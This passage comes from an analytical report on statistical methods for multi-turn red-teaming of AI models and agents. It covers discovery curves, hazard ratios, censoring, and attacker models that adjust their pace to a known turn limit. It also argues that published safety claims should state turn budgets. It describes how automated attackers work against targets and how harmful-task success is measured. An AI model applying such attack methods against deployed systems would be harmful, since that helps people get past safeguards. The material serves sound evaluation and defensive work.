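STING, the testing framework in *Helpful to a Fault*, applies these methods to attacks on AI agents. The study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used 44 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public collection. Each task was worded four ways, for a total of 176 prompt instances. The attacker could try up to ten strategies on each instance, with up to ten turns per strategy, and the harness moved on after the first success.

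The "discovery curve" in this analysis, Dis(s), gives the share of prompt instances on which at least one of the first s strategies succeeded. Its horizontal axis is the number of strategies, not turns. The turn budget stays at ten, so the curve shows how much the attacker gains from restarts and is not evidence about longer conversations. Only its first point, Dis(1), matches the ASR(T) of a single conversation, with T = 10.

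*Helpful to a Fault* condenses each curve into one number, the Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, or RMJD. It is the area under the discovery curve:

RMJD(S_max) = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(S_max),

where S_max is the largest number of strategies allowed. The same sum works for turns. In the worked example it is 0.10 + 0.28 + 0.40 + 0.46, or 1.24. Dividing by the four budgets gives 31%, the average ASR over budgets of one to four turns.

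The area separates targets that end at the same ASR but fail at different speeds. If all 46 successes had come at turn one, the area would be 1.84, and if they had all come at turn four, it would be 0.46. The area can't replace the curve, though. A target with an ASR of 31% at every budget would have the same area as the example, 1.24, even though its ASR at four turns is 15 points lower. The area also depends on S_max, so results from tests with different limits aren't comparable.

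Qwen3-Next had the highest RMJD of the five target models, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order was the same at different numbers of strategies, so for this attacker, a shorter test would have ranked the models the same way.

Here, the early part of the curve is a fairly safe estimate of the results under a lower limit. The framework wrote its plans in batches of ten and reused them for attacks in several languages, so a limit of five strategies would probably have left the first five unchanged. On AgentHarm's 100-point scale of how fully an agent carries out a harmful task, Qwen3-Next averaged 67.8 with five strategies and 72.7 with ten, while GPT-5.1 averaged 29.7 and 34.1.

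The study also compared attack languages using hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 2 means that the chance of a first success at each strategy is roughly double the chance in the reference condition, here English. The calculation uses a Cox model,

h(s | x) = h₀(s) × exp(βx),

where h₀(s) is the hazard in English, x marks the language and exp(β) is the hazard ratio. Each harmful task has its own h₀(s), so the model compares languages on the same task and a language can't look dangerous merely because its tasks were easier.

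For Telugu attacks on Qwen3-Next, the 95% interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.44 to 0.74, well below 1. Yet after ten strategies the success rates were close, at 80.1% in Telugu and 85.2% in English. Much of the difference was probably in how many strategies a successful attack took, which the final rate doesn't show. The transcripts suggested that the agent often failed to complete the harmful task because it used its tools imperfectly in Telugu, so the difference isn't good evidence that the model was safer in that language.

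Across the three models and six languages, 5 of the 18 intervals excluded a ratio of 1. Chance alone would produce about one such interval. The raised hazards were all on Gemini 3 Flash, for French, Ukrainian and Urdu.

The confidence intervals on the discovery curves are probably too narrow. Greenwood's formula treats the 176 prompt instances as independent, but they are 44 tasks, each worded four ways, and an agent that helps with one wording is likely to help with the others. If the four wordings always gave the same result, the study would have only 44 independent cases, and the intervals should be twice as wide. Drawing whole tasks at random, each with all four of its wordings, would give more realistic intervals.

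A grid could show restarts and turns separately. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures ordinary task performance by Pass@(K,T), the chance that at least one of K separate runs succeeds within T turns each. The earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the equivalent measure for attacks, ASR(K,T), if p_i is replaced with p_i(T), the chance that a single conversation about goal i succeeds within T turns. This assumes that the attacker learns nothing from one conversation to the next. If it does learn, the tester has to count successes in the order the conversations ran. Either way, a log of the strategy and turn of each success would be enough to fill in the grid up to the test's limits on restarts and turns.

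### Conversation rounds and agent steps

Other studies use the same mathematics with different units of time and different events. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) counts conversation rounds, which is close to counting turns. Nine models answered factual questions correctly, then received up to eight messages pressing them to change their answers. The event was the first wrong answer, and a conversation with no wrong answer by round eight was censored. The data covers 36,951 turns.

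The researchers also used the formula for the next k turns, with k set to 2, as a warning system. It raised an alert before the first wrong answer in 76% of the test conversations that failed, and raised at least one alert in 19% of those that didn't. The pressing messages came from fixed templates, and a wrong answer to an exam question isn't a harmful reply, so the hazards themselves don't apply to red-teaming.

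In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) count an agent's decision steps. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward and stop, or wait for a larger one. The event was taking the small reward. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, the hazard stayed nearly flat for some models, was highest at the start for others, and for two of them rose again late in the run.

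These agents saw the current step number and knew when the waiting would end. The late rise may therefore depend on how close the end was rather than how many steps had passed. If so, a ten-step version of the task would show the rise before step ten, and the first ten steps of the original runs would give the wrong curve for that version.

### When the attacker knows its limit

The same problem arises in red-teaming. Microsoft's PyRIT code for the Crescendo attack gives the attacking model the turn limit in its opening instructions. Before each message, it also gives the model the current turn number and the total. After a retry, the model gets the same turn number again.

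An attacker that is told its turn budget can delay its harmful request on turn 3 of 10, but must make it by turn 3 of 3. If the attacker does delay, the first three turns of a ten-turn test will understate ASR(3). They could also overstate it, because rushing to the request in a three-turn test may provoke refusals that a slower approach would avoid.

Models can adapt to a turn limit in other tasks. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a GPT-5.1 chat model negotiate a job offer. At every limit from five to nine total messages, the models reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. When the limit was in seconds and the models were told it only once, they exchanged nearly seven messages on average and reached a deal in 4% of negotiations. The models probably settled sooner when they knew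 they had only five messages, though they might have reached some of those deals that early anyway.

The form of the reminder mattered too. Telling the models before each message how many seconds remained raised the deal rate from 4% to 32%. PyRIT's attacker gets an updated count at every turn, measured in turns, the unit that the negotiating models handled best.

However, models don't automatically pace themselves to a budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told two small Qwen3.5 models their total and remaining budgets at every turn of a task. Without special training, the models struggled to finish within the budget. Training that penalised going over budget taught them to adjust their use to the stated budget, including budgets they hadn't seen.

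An attacker trained with one turn limit may do poorly with a shorter one. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train Qwen3-8B on coding tasks with a limit of ten turns. They then gave the model eight attempts at each task under various limits and told it the limit each time.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Solved with a quarter of the turns | Solved with all ten turns |
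|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.8% | 56.8% |
| Trained at the full limit | 31.5% | 66.5% |
| Trained at varied limits | 45.5% | 66.8% |

Training at the full limit improved the model's results with ten turns but worsened them with a quarter as many. If attackers behave similarly, a short test using an attacker trained only on ten-turn conversations would make the target look safer than it is. Training at varied limits removed the loss. The table covers coding agents rather than attackers, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is in red-teaming.

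### Dropouts, hazard ratios and the last turn

Kaplan–Meier estimation also assumes that conversations that break off early would have gone on to succeed at the same rate as those that continued. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021) distinguishes two versions of this assumption. Censoring is completely independent if it is unrelated to the outcome and to every known characteristic of the case. It is conditionally independent if it is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same characteristics, such as conversations about the same kind of harm.

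A turn limit that is the same for every conversation satisfies the stricter version. Medical studies have a similar cut-off, the date when the study ends. Patients who drop out are harder to deal with because their reasons may be related to their health. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (2022) notes that its main method doesn't apply to such dropouts.

In red-teaming, a conversation can end early because the attacking model refuses to continue. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) ended a conversation if the attacker declined to write a message twice in a row. Attackers may be most likely to decline especially harmful goals, which targets may also resist most firmly. The remaining conversations would then be easier for the attacker, and Kaplan–Meier would overestimate the ASR. In early trials, GPT-4 declined about 85% of requests to write attacks, so a test with an ordinary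 model as the attacker could lose a very large share of its conversations this way.

The rule doesn't seem to have ended any of the 15 conversations in the main test, which ran for up to ten rounds each. The published average of 8.2 rounds for Gemini 3.1 Pro matches one success at round one and four conversations that ran all ten rounds. But the attacker declined three times, always in conversations with Gemini, and each time used up a round without sending the target anything. An attack can't succeed in such a round, so the tester should leave that conversation out of the hazard's denominator for that round.

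The tester can at least put bounds on the effect of dropouts. In the worked example, the four-turn ASR is 36% if none of the 28 lost conversations would have succeeded and 64% if all would have. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 46% lies between these bounds, but the tester can't tell from the data whether it is right. Publishing the reason for each early ending would help readers judge the estimate. A network failure probably doesn't bias it. An ending is more worrying if the harness stopped because the target resisted too firmly, as the simulated user could do in *CoMPASS*.

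Using a hazard ratio also requires assuming that the ratio stays the same throughout the conversation. In the earlier example of two models whose curves cross, model A's hazard is about a quarter of model B's at the first turn and eight times B's afterwards, so no single ratio describes the pair. Li and colleagues tested the assumption and found that it failed for several of their measures, especially how abruptly the subject changed from one message to the next.

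Their Cox models also predicted late failures badly. On a scale where 0 is perfect and a constant guess of 50% scores 0.25, the prediction error rose from 0.12 at round one to 0.45 at round eight. The kind of model they prefer, which treats each factor as stretching or shrinking the time to failure, did much better. One version scored 0.000 at round eight, which is suspiciously good because 52 of the 140 test conversations never failed. That score may result from the cut-off, since no conversation in the data runs past round eight and a forecast that none will survive it can't be proved wrong. The Kaplan–Meier curve doesn't depend on the constant-ratio assumption, so it is safest to publish the curve alongside any ratio.

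Any estimate of ASR(T) beyond the last observed turn requires an assumption about how the hazard continues. The four-turn example has an ASR of 46% and a final hazard of 10%, and different continuations of the hazard fit these data equally well.

| Hazard after turn 4 | ASR(10) |
|---|---|
| drops to zero | 46% |
| halves at every turn | 51% |
| stays at 10% | 71% |

The final hazard is itself uncertain because it comes from 6 successes in 60 conversations, which is compatible with a true hazard of about 5% to 20%. Even if the hazard stayed constant from then on, ASR(10) could be about 60% to 86%.

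A success rate can keep rising past a study's turn limit, as *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) found for one pair of models. The main study tested whether one AI agent could shift another's position within 16 turns. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 trying to influence GPT-5.4-mini, the researchers also ran separate small tests with limits of 8, 16, 32 and 64 turns, and the success rate rose at every step. They describe it as levelling off near 64 turns, but they tried no longer limit, so the data don't establish whether it would have risen further.

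### Randomising the turn budget

A tester can check for pacing by giving each conversation a randomly chosen turn limit and telling the attacker the limit. For example, the limits could be 3, 5 and 10 turns, with each of 500 goals getting one conversation under each limit, in random order. The target, judge, retries and temperature stay the same. The tester then compares the success rates at the same turn under different limits. The figures below are invented.

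| Limit given to the attacker | Success by turn 3 | Success by turn 5 | Success by turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 turns | 44% | – | – |
| 5 turns | 37% | 52% | – |
| 10 turns | 30% | 43% | 62% |

If the attacker didn't pace itself, the percentages in each column would differ only by chance. Here, ASR(3) is 44% for an attacker that knows it has three turns, but 30% when calculated from the ten-turn conversations. With 500 conversations per limit, the standard error of that difference is about three points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The tester should therefore report the last figure in each row, 44%, 52% and 62% for the three budgets, and shouldn't use the ten-turn curve to estimate results for the budgets in between.

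If the columns agree, the tester can pool the data. All 1,500 conversations contribute to the hazard estimates for turns one to three, 1,000 to the estimates for turns four and five, and 500 to the rest. Conversations with a short limit count as censored at that limit, which doesn't bias the estimates because the limits were random. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), a related study of how long it takes a model to produce an unsafe output, also constructs its own censoring times so that the independence assumption holds.

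Researchers already use random budgets in training. Lamb and colleagues drew each budget independently of the task, and Zhu and colleagues drew theirs from ten equally likely levels, the lowest being a tenth of the full limit. Independence also matters for measurement, because if the tester gave the longest limits to the hardest goals, a difference in difficulty would look like a difference in pacing.

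Testers could also run a set of ten-turn conversations without telling the attacker the limit. With PyRIT's Crescendo, they would have to remove it from both the opening instructions and the reminder before each message. An attacker that doesn't know the limit can't adjust to it, so its results after the first three turns are a fair estimate of what it would achieve in a three-turn conversation. Comparing these results at each turn with those for known limits would show how much the attacker gains from being able to plan.

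The randomised test needs at most 18 turns per goal across the three limits, compared with 30 for three ten-turn conversations. However, it collects less data on the late turns, because only a third of the conversations can reach them. A small test could also miss pacing. With 100 conversations per limit and success rates near 40%, the standard error of a difference is about seven percentage points if the results are independent, so a real gap of ten points could easily be mistaken for chance. Reliably detecting a gap of five points would take about 1,500 conversations per limit, or somewhat fewer if the same goals appear under every limit.

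## Should a safety claim state its turn budget?

A claim about a model's harm rate should state the turn budget, because people compare such claims, and a rate over five turns is a different quantity from a rate over twenty. Readers need to know the budget to tell whether a comparison is fair, though the attacker, the retries and the judge also matter.

### What developers and standards bodies publish

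A system card accompanies a new model and describes the developer's safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 begins with a summary that separates single-turn and multi-turn results. Opus 5.5 gave harmless replies to single harmful requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5. In multi-turn tests, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons, worse on surveillance and influence operations, and about the same on child safety and mental health. The summary gives no turn budget, retry limit or scoring rule for any of these results. Someone who reads only the summary will learn that the model got worse in conversations about surveillance, but not how long those conversations were.

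Anthropic's summaries for other models are similar. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and that its multi-turn results were about the same as those of Mythos 5. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with changing threats. The update is sensible, but Sonnet 5's results are comparable with an older model's only if the older model also took the updated tests under the same limits.

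Published safety results can also lack details other than the turn budget. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi complains that OpenAI's card for that model includes a score without an exact description of what it measures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) checked nine public documents about frontier models and found only one result with both the number of harmful outcomes and the number of trials. Kaur calls this review preliminary, but if it is roughly right, most readers can't calculate a margin of error.

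Conley and Chang write that neither the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nor the EU's AI Act specifies whether testing should be single-turn or multi-turn. NIST calls for adversarial testing in its AI Risk Management Framework and in the companion profile for generative AI. Article 15 of the AI Act will require robustness and cybersecurity testing of high-risk systems from December 2027. Conley and Chang want stricter rules, and Cisco sells the kind of testing that such rules would require, but their claim is easy to check against the published texts. If they are right, a developer could satisfy either set of requirements with a single-turn test.

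MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark has a different problem because its more than 43,000 prompts, in 12 hazard categories, are all single-turn. Its developers acknowledge that it can therefore assess only hazards in the content of a reply. The limit is at least public, since anyone familiar with the benchmark knows that its turn budget is 1.

### The argument for stating the budget

One argument for stating the turn budget, T, is that the measured rate depends on it. Ozmen and Majumdar's attacks, for example, succeeded in about 61% of conversations within five turns and 69.6% within eight. Kaur argues more generally that a harm rate belongs to the combination of model, attack method, scoring rule, threat model and way of sampling replies, rather than to the model alone. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

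Sometimes the turn budget makes little difference. In the persuasive-essay test by Nogueira and colleagues, the fourth and fifth turns together added only two or three points. But readers know this only because the study published its results for each turn.

People also compare harm rates, and developers encourage them to. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. Anthropic describes such an evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. In a conversation, the input includes all the earlier turns, so the turn budget limits which inputs the test can contain. For example, a five-turn test can't include a request that follows ten earlier exchanges.

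A comparison needs the same quantity on both sides. In the drug-trial analogy from Chouldechova and colleagues, suppose that 65% of patients survive two years on a new treatment and 40% survive three years on the standard one. These figures don't show that the new treatment is better, because they cover different periods. A larger trial would make both figures more precise, and a significance test would confirm that they differ, but the treatments might still be equally good.

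The same mistake occurs in published red-teaming results. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, in which one had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. For the first attack, the testers generated 392 replies per prompt and scored the one that looked most harmful. For the second, they generated only one reply per prompt. The first attack may well be better, but we can't tell from these figures. Researchers often can't correct such a mismatch afterwards because the testers didn't keep detailed enough records.

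The analogy fits turn budgets closely, since survival after T years and survival after T turns are the same kind of function. It is less exact in that a year is equally long for every patient, while how much of an attack a turn contains can vary greatly.

The argument for stating a turn budget applies to claims about rates. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming whose purpose is to find examples of failure. If a tester shows that a model gave dangerous instructions at turn 14, the example is still valid whatever the turn budget was. Two tests by the same developer with the same unstated budget are also comparable, but outsiders have to take the developer's word that the budget didn't change. A default budget can change without anyone mentioning it, as Petri's did when it went from 15 turns to 30.

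### Cisco's proposal

Conley and Chang propose that developers publish single-turn and multi-turn rates side by side. They also want every release to include a separate rate for each family of attack strategies. In their tests, the average rates for five strategy families ranged only from 20% to 30%, but within each family, the most and least resistant models were at least 79 points apart. They suggest that buyers ask vendors for the paired rates, or pay for an independent multi-turn test if a vendor won't provide them. A person should review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, which was true of eight of the 15 models they tested.

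Publishing both rates is better than publishing only a single-turn rate. But "multi-turn" can mean any number of turns from two up, and the proposal doesn't call for developers to state the number. That number can change the outcome of the 15-point rule. Model A from the earlier example, for instance, has a 4% chance of giving way at every turn.

| Turn budget of the multi-turn test | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate | Gap | Review? |
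|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0% | 18.5% | 14.5 points | no |
| 10 | 4.0% | 33.5% | 29.5 points | yes |

A developer could avoid the review by halving the length of the test. The rule also ignores how high the rates are. A model that fails 60% of the time on both tests would pass. Claude Opus 4.5 passed even though its rate rose about fivefold, because the increase was only nine points. The rule is a reasonable way to decide which models need a closer look if everyone uses the same turn budget and the same goals for both tests.

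### Is a turn the right unit?

Zhang and colleagues found that extra retries and restarts can raise the success rate within the same five turns. Results from tests with the same turn budget are therefore not always comparable, so a safety claim should state its limits on retries and restarts as well as its turn budget.

A tester could state the number of interactions instead of the turn budget. This better measures how many tries the attacker had, but it doesn't distinguish one conversation of 20 turns from 20 conversations of one turn each. If a model agrees with a user's delusion only after a long build-up, only the 20-turn conversation could reveal the problem.

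A budget stated in money is attractive because it applies to any kind of attack, but prices change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which is less than for the previous versions. A faster mode costs twice as much. If an attacking model cost this much and conversations used as much text as in the earlier cost example, a limit of $1 for the attacker's side of each conversation would pay for 20 turns at the standard price but only 13 in the faster mode.

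Expert hours are a sensible measure for human attackers, such as the testers in the Scale AI study, but for automated attackers the hours depend mostly on how many conversations run at once.

Money and hours measure the resources an attack uses, interactions measure how often the attacker tried, and turns measure how much conversation was in the target's context. A claim about what a determined criminal could afford needs to state both the cost and the turn budget, because the same money can buy one long conversation or many short ones.

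The attacker's skill may matter more than any of these. In the persuasive-essay test, changing the attacking model more than doubled the harm rate for Claude Opus 4.7. Naming the attacking model helps, but most readers can't judge its skill well from the name.

Kaur suggests measuring an attacker's skill with a positive control, in which the same attack is run against a model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the attack succeeds on them. Anthropic already has suitable models. For one test of Opus 5.5, it used a variant with reduced safety training that helps with nearly anything. If an attacker succeeds on 90% of goals against a variant like that and on none against the released model, the safety training probably made the difference. If it succeeds on only 5% against the variant, its failure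 against the released model is much weaker evidence that the safety training works. Both runs have to use the same turn budget, because otherwise the control measures a different attack.

A high success rate on the control isn't enough either. Write q₁ for the chance that an attack succeeds if the model is unsafe, and q₀ for the chance that it succeeds if the model is acceptably safe. When one independent attempt fails, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

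Λ = (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, Λ is 0.1/0.9, so a single failed attempt divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 85%, a failed attempt divides the odds by only 1.5, and even five failed attempts are weaker evidence than one in the first case. Both attacks succeed equally often against unsafe models, but the second also succeeds against most safe ones, so its failure is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

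### Thresholds, selective quotation and capped products

One long test supplies most of the data needed to publish a full curve of ASR(T), the attack success rate within T turns, unless the attacker adjusts its pace to the turn limit.

If two models' curves cross, each developer can selectively quote the turn budget at which its own model looks better. But a developer that publishes only a single rate can make the same choice before publication, and readers will never see the alternatives. Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories, sampling plan and decision criteria in advance. They could register the turn budget for the headline figure in the same document. A developer that later quoted a different point on the curve would then have to explain why.

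Regulators may need a single threshold so that companies can tell whether they have complied, and a rule such as "no more than 10% within ten turns" provides one. Without the turn budget, the standard would change with the length of the test. Model A would pass a 10% limit in a two-turn test, with an ASR of 7.8%, but fail it in a three-turn test, with 11.5%.

The turn budget also affects how large a test the regulator should require. Kaur bases the required strength of evidence on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A test without failures must then lower the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of goals and an acceptable one on 0.5%, the regulator needs 915 independent trials without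 a failure. If ten turns raised those rates to 5% and 2.5%, the same formula would require only 178. The ten-turn test would use fewer goals but up to 1,780 turns, so it wouldn't necessarily be cheaper.

If a company's product ends every chat after five turns, results for 20 turns are irrelevant to any single conversation, and the company should say that its safety claim covers five turns because of the cap. It should also say whether users can start a new chat immediately, since the cap doesn't limit restarts, and whether the product remembers earlier chats. The claim wouldn't cover the same model in another company's product that has no cap.

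### Disclose T, publish the curve or fix the budget

These replies point to three possible remedies.

| Remedy | Which results become comparable | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State T beside the rate | tests that happened to use the same T | almost none | no help if the budgets differ |
| Publish ASR(T) for every T up to the limit | any two tests, up to the shorter limit | small, if the harness logs the turn of each success | misleading if the attacker paces itself |
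| Fix T from a threat model | all tests that use the same threat model | new tests where the old budget was different | hard to justify a particular number |

A safety claim should state its turn budget, T, because doing so takes only a few words and lets readers recognise when two results aren't comparable. Publishing the curve of attack success rate (ASR) against number of turns also lets readers compare tests with different budgets. If one laboratory tests for eight turns and another for 20, both will have an ASR(8) to compare.

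Fixing T is more ambitious. A threat model might describe a teenager who gives up after a few refusals or a paid professional who can spend a week on one goal, and these would require very different budgets. It is hard to find out how long real attackers continue. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks. Data on ordinary chats is a poor substitute, because someone who wants help with a weapon may be far more patient than someone who wants a recipe.

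Increasing the turn budget usually makes a test more informative at first, because differences between models are easier to detect when failures are more common. Kaur calculates that four of eight well-known test suites are big enough to reliably detect a halving of the harm rate if it starts at 8%, but none is if it starts at 1%. If nearly every model fails within 100 turns, however, a 100-turn test no longer separates safe models from unsafe ones, and a regulator would learn more from the results at an earlier turn.

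Any fixed turn budget will be partly a convention, like five-year survival in cancer research. That is acceptable for a headline figure as long as the results for other numbers of turns are also available. Developers should be required to disclose the turn budget they used, even before there is agreement on the right one.

### What zero successes in 300 goals supports

Suppose a developer announces that an automated attacker failed on all 300 harmful goals in a test. The attacker had one conversation per goal and a budget of five turns. The result shows only that the attacker failed within those limits, though readers are likely to conclude that the model is safe from such attacks.

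If the true success rate is p and the goals are independent, the chance of no successes in 300 is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of the 95% upper bound on ASR(5), which here is 1%. Kaur's figure agrees. If the true rate is 1%, 299 trials are enough to keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, and at higher rates that chance is even lower. The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that ASR(5) is at most about 1% for this attacker, judge and kind of goal.

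For 20 turns, the test gives no upper bound. Even if ASR(5) were exactly zero, the later turns could go in very different ways.

| Hazard at each turn from 6 to 20 | ASR(20) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 79% |

The 300 conversations stopped at turn five, so they are equally compatible with every row. To get a bound, the developer would have to assume something about the later turns. If the average hazard in those turns were no higher than in the first five, the upper bound for 20 turns would be 3.9%. Hazards fell over time in most of the turn-by-turn studies, which gives this assumption some support. But it may not hold for attackers who deliberately spend their first turns building rapport, because those turns barely test the model's resistance.

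The reverse inference is safer, because a clean result over 20 turns also covers the first five, unless the attacker paced itself.

Even the 1% bound depends on what counts as a trial. The test had 300 conversations of five turns each, and a careless tester might count every turn as a trial, which would give 1,500 trials and lower the bound to 0.2%. Kaur warns against this. When an attacker adapts each message to the last reply, the messages form a single campaign, which should count as one trial.

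Anthropic's card for Claude 2, an old model, shows how easily the rate per prompt can be confused with the rate per reply. The model gave a reply worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, so Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt and didn't publish how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. The rate per reply would have been more useful to users, since replies are what they receive, but readers can't calculate it from the card.

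The goals may not be independent either, because different wordings of one task tend to get the same result. Suppose the 300 goals came from 30 templates with ten versions each, and the correlation between versions was 0.1. The beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends for such data, would give an upper bound of about 1.4% instead of 1%. If all ten versions of a template always got the same result, the test would have only 30 independent trials and the bound would be 9.5%.

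The judge can also miss successful attacks. If it recognised only 80% of them, the bound on the true rate would rise from 1% to about 1.2%. The bound applies only to goals like those in the test. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled real users' messages. Real attackers' prompts may resemble the benchmarks more than ordinary users' messages do, but too little data is public to check this.

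The result is even weaker evidence that a model is safer than its predecessor. Suppose attacks on the older model succeeded for 3 out of the same number of goals. If the two models were equally safe, all three successes would still occur on the older model about one time in eight. Kaur estimates that reliably detecting a drop in attack success rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 trials per model.

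### A model disclosure

Kaur offers a reporting template with 22 entries, including the number of trials, the unit of a trial, the number of replies per prompt and the success rate on a positive control. The turn budget has no entry of its own and would have to go under the method of attack. A developer could cover the most important items in a paragraph. This one is for the hypothetical test, with invented details:

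> Our automated attacker achieved none of 300 harmful goals within five turns (ASR(5) = 0%). It had one conversation per goal, could retry up to three times in each, and could not restart, so it called the model at most eight times per goal. We told it about the five-turn limit. We counted a success if the judge gave any reply at least 4 out of 5 for harm, including replies the software later deleted. The 95% upper bound on ASR(5) is 1.0% if the goals are independent, and 1.4% if we allow for the 30 templates they came from. With the same limits, the attacker achieved 212 of the 300 goals against a version of the model without safety training. We chose five turns because our product ends each chat there. Users can start a new chat immediately, and we did not test that. We ran no conversation beyond five turns, so this result sets no upper bound for longer ones.
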